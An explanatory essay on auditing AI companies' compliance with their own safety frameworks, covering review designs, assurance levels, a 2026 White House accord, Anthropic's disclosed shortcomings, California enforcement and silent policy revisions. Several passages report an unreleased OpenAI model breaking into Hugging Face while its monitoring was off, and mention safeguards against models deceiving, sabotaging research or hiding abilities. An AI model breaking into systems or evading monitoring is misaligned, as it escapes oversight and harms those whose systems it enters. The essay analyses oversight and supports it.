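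The reviewer could be an accounting firm, a law firm, a security auditor or an organisation that tests AI models, such as METR. Accountants know how to trace a decision through a company's records, but may not recognise a poor test of a model. For more ambitious reviews, Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest pairing one of the four biggest accounting firms with AI specialists.

Evidence that a lab follows its own release rules can be sorted into four kinds. For a rule that leadership must confirm a model's safeguards before release, structural evidence, such as an organisation chart, shows who is supposed to decide. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports, shows how the decision should work. Operational evidence includes interviews, in which an engineer might reveal that the lab set the launch date before gathering evidence about the safeguards. Technical evidence, such as the logs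 of a monitoring system, can show whether the safeguards were running on the day of release.

The reviewer can compare this evidence directly with the framework's text or first turn the framework into a list of specific controls, as in the hospital's table. Another method is to rate how mature each process is. Homewood and colleagues set out three versions of the whole review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
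|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluators | Accounting firm and experts in each field |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
| Public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
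| If the company falls short | Nothing has to wait | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would tell the public very little. A company could fail it and still truthfully announce that a review had taken place.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because people tend to work better when they expect an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. Competitors could benefit too. For example, a credible review could show OpenAI whether a rival really lacks safeguards before OpenAI adjusts its own requirements in response.

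The main risk is a leak, because reviewers may see security arrangements and training methods that a thief or a competitor would want. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That number covers all kinds of outside firms, so it doesn't show how often a review leads to a leak. Companies can reduce the risk by recording which files a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

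Reviews take up managers' and lawyers' time. Some of the expense is the same for a small company as for a large one, so small companies may not be able to afford a review. Staff may be less frank if they think the reviewer will repeat what they say. A mistaken review could damage a careful company's reputation or give false reassurance about a careless one.

Under its current policy, Anthropic promises an outside compliance review about once a year. The review covers the main procedural commitments but not the quality of the outcomes. The reviewer could therefore confirm that the chief executive and the safety officer approved a risk report, even if the report's conclusion was wrong. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the result of the review.

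### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including models that only staff use. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, and an audit of public products alone could not have found that gap.

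Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far to trust the findings:

| Level | Access | Confidence | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information, much of it chosen by the company | The auditor can mainly speak about one system, and relies heavily on the company's statements | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
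| AAL-2 | More non-public information, covering the company's practices as a whole | Fewer conclusions depend on the company's word | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Deep access to the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | The auditor takes little on trust but cannot fully rule out deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to check for anything important that the company is hiding | The auditor can rule out deception that would change the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

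Suppose a company says that it monitors every internal use of its most capable models. At the first level, an auditor might read the company's description and test the monitor on one model. At the second, she might also examine logs and interview the engineers who run the monitor. To rule out deception, she would need to confirm that no unmonitored model exists, perhaps by accounting for how the company uses all its computing power. Nobody can yet do that reliably without exposing the company's secrets.

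A high assurance level means only that readers can trust the audit's finding, which may be that the company is unsafe. An AAL-2 audit that finds serious faults is more useful than an AAL-1 audit that finds none.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance, and would return after a major release or serious incident. Automated checks would monitor faster changes, such as new settings in a live system.

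### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

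The first layer is a set of controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour during training and deployment, and stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people, so it doesn't have to rely on the chief executive's account.

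The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five:

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
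| 31 December 2026 | Present a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and review compliance |

The pledge to have the committee meet is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement in which the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but "will aim" to have the committee meet.

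The dates are also close together. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee may then meet on the day those standards are due, before the auditor has had time to test them. At that first meeting, the committee can review whether the company has hired people and written documents, but probably not whether the controls work.

As Stan points out, the promises are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, so a company that misses a date faces no penalty under it, though Trump called the accord morally binding. The reported terms also don't specify how much the auditor may see, who counts as independent or whether the public will learn the result. The companies could settle most of this by stating in their contracts which assurance level the audit should reach and when the auditor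 will report.

### What checks have found so far

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that the Biden administration had secured from AI companies, starting in 2023, without a way to check whether the companies kept them. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each of 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

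The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

The scores measure how much outsiders can confirm. A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. This limitation matters most for security, because a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done for each commitment, for example six months after making it. The 2026 accord goes further than the 2023 commitments by adding auditors and board committees, but outsiders will benefit only if somebody publishes the auditors' and committees' findings.

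There is less evidence on whether developers follow their safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have rarely assessed this, partly because no standard audit exists.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from a company's own admissions. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and disclosed four shortcomings:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
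- It had replaced the test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous rule required.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The third is the most worrying, because a weak test can miss a dangerous ability. A reviewer who only compared dates would have found the three-day delay but missed the weak tests.

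In response, the company extended the interval from three months to six, clarified the ambiguous rule, and changed the policy to reflect that it couldn't measure the safety margin. It also began tracking the gaps in the weak tests. The longer interval is defensible, because rushed tests may well be worse than slightly late ones. But a company that writes its own rules can deal with a breach by changing the rule, and a reviewer should record when it does.

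A later dispute concerns when Anthropic published a report on Mythos Preview. Smith's *Anthropic May Have Violated Its Own RSP* summarises a LessWrong post on the subject. The summary is AI-generated, so its details are worth checking against the post. The version of the policy then in force required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model affected its risk analysis when it publicly deployed that model. Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April 2026, but companies such as Apple and Google had already been using the model for several weeks.

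The post argues that this early access was already public deployment, because Anthropic apparently treated the 7 April release to 40 more organisations as public. Most people wouldn't call access for a few invited partners "public", but the policy doesn't define the term. The post's author thought the delay made little difference to safety, and was more concerned that the company seemed unable to follow a checklist.

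### Allegations and lawsuits in California

A regulator, unlike an invited reviewer, can compel a company to hand over evidence. California's SB 53 makes parts of a company's safety framework enforceable and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. New York has a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to pass one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California's choices in applying its law will affect how other governments oversee AI.

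The first prominent allegation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

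OpenAI called that reading wrong, though it accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said a high cybersecurity rating did not trigger the safeguards by itself, as it had explained in the safety report released with the model. That explanation may reflect what the framework's writers always meant, but by publishing it alongside the release, OpenAI was judging its own compliance. An outside reviewer could have asked for documents showing how staff understood the rule before the model existed.

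The break-in at Hugging Face led to a formal investigation by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. He announced it in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

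The court has not yet decided whether these allegations are true. OpenAI's chief scientist had earlier said that the company underestimated the model. If it did, OpenAI may not have known how dangerous the tests were, but it could still have known that the monitoring was off.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and that its sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. The state would therefore have to rely on other laws to address the break-in itself. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

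### When the rules change

A compliance reviewer has to know which rules applied on the day of each decision. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of frontier developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the person responsible or the strength of a commitment.

Developers' accounts of their revisions didn't clearly identify 64% of the material changes. This falls to 30% if changes mentioned only in general terms count as identified. About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers didn't clearly identify 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

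The direction of the changes is less certain than the percentages suggest. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in another way. A language model did the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. Some of the weakened rules may also have been impractical, like Anthropic's three-month deadline.

Developers also changed the text of nine files while keeping the same web address or version label. A reviewer should therefore save each version and record its fingerprint. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its revisions, which makes them easier to check. California requires developers to justify material changes, but Zhu argues that they should also have to list every change, because a developer can give a reason for a revision without disclosing everything in it.

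### Whether a certificate is worth having

An auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, since the company can hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. They also want other ways of paying for audits, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Auditors can also depend on a company in ways that don't involve money. METR worked unpaid on Claude Opus 5.5, for example, but Anthropic could edit its summary.

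Anthropic's policy sets conditions for the people who review its risk reports. For example, their income and reputation should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. The policy sets no such conditions for the annual compliance reviewer, who would need the same independence.

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, and Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors may have to publish only a summary. The full report would go to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. Readers of the summary can't check the evidence, but the auditor can still publish its conclusions, the assurance level and a list of what the company refused to show. If the company controls those parts too, readers have little reason to trust the summary.

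A harder objection is that a company can pass an audit by following a weak policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power. A company that promises little can easily comply, while one with strict deadlines may fail an audit because it missed one by three days. If customers and politicians see only whether a company complied, companies have a reason to promise less.

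Outsiders can judge for themselves whether a published policy is weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. But outsiders can't tell from the text whether a company follows its policy, so a compliance review gives them information they couldn't otherwise get. It can also expose vague promises, because a reviewer who tries to check whether a model was "significantly more capable" will have to ask what that means.

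A compliance certificate is worth having if it names the version of the policy, lists the rules that the reviewer could not test, and makes clear that nobody assessed whether the policy was strict enough. It should also list any rule that the company has relaxed since the last review, because otherwise the company could pass every year while weakening its rules.
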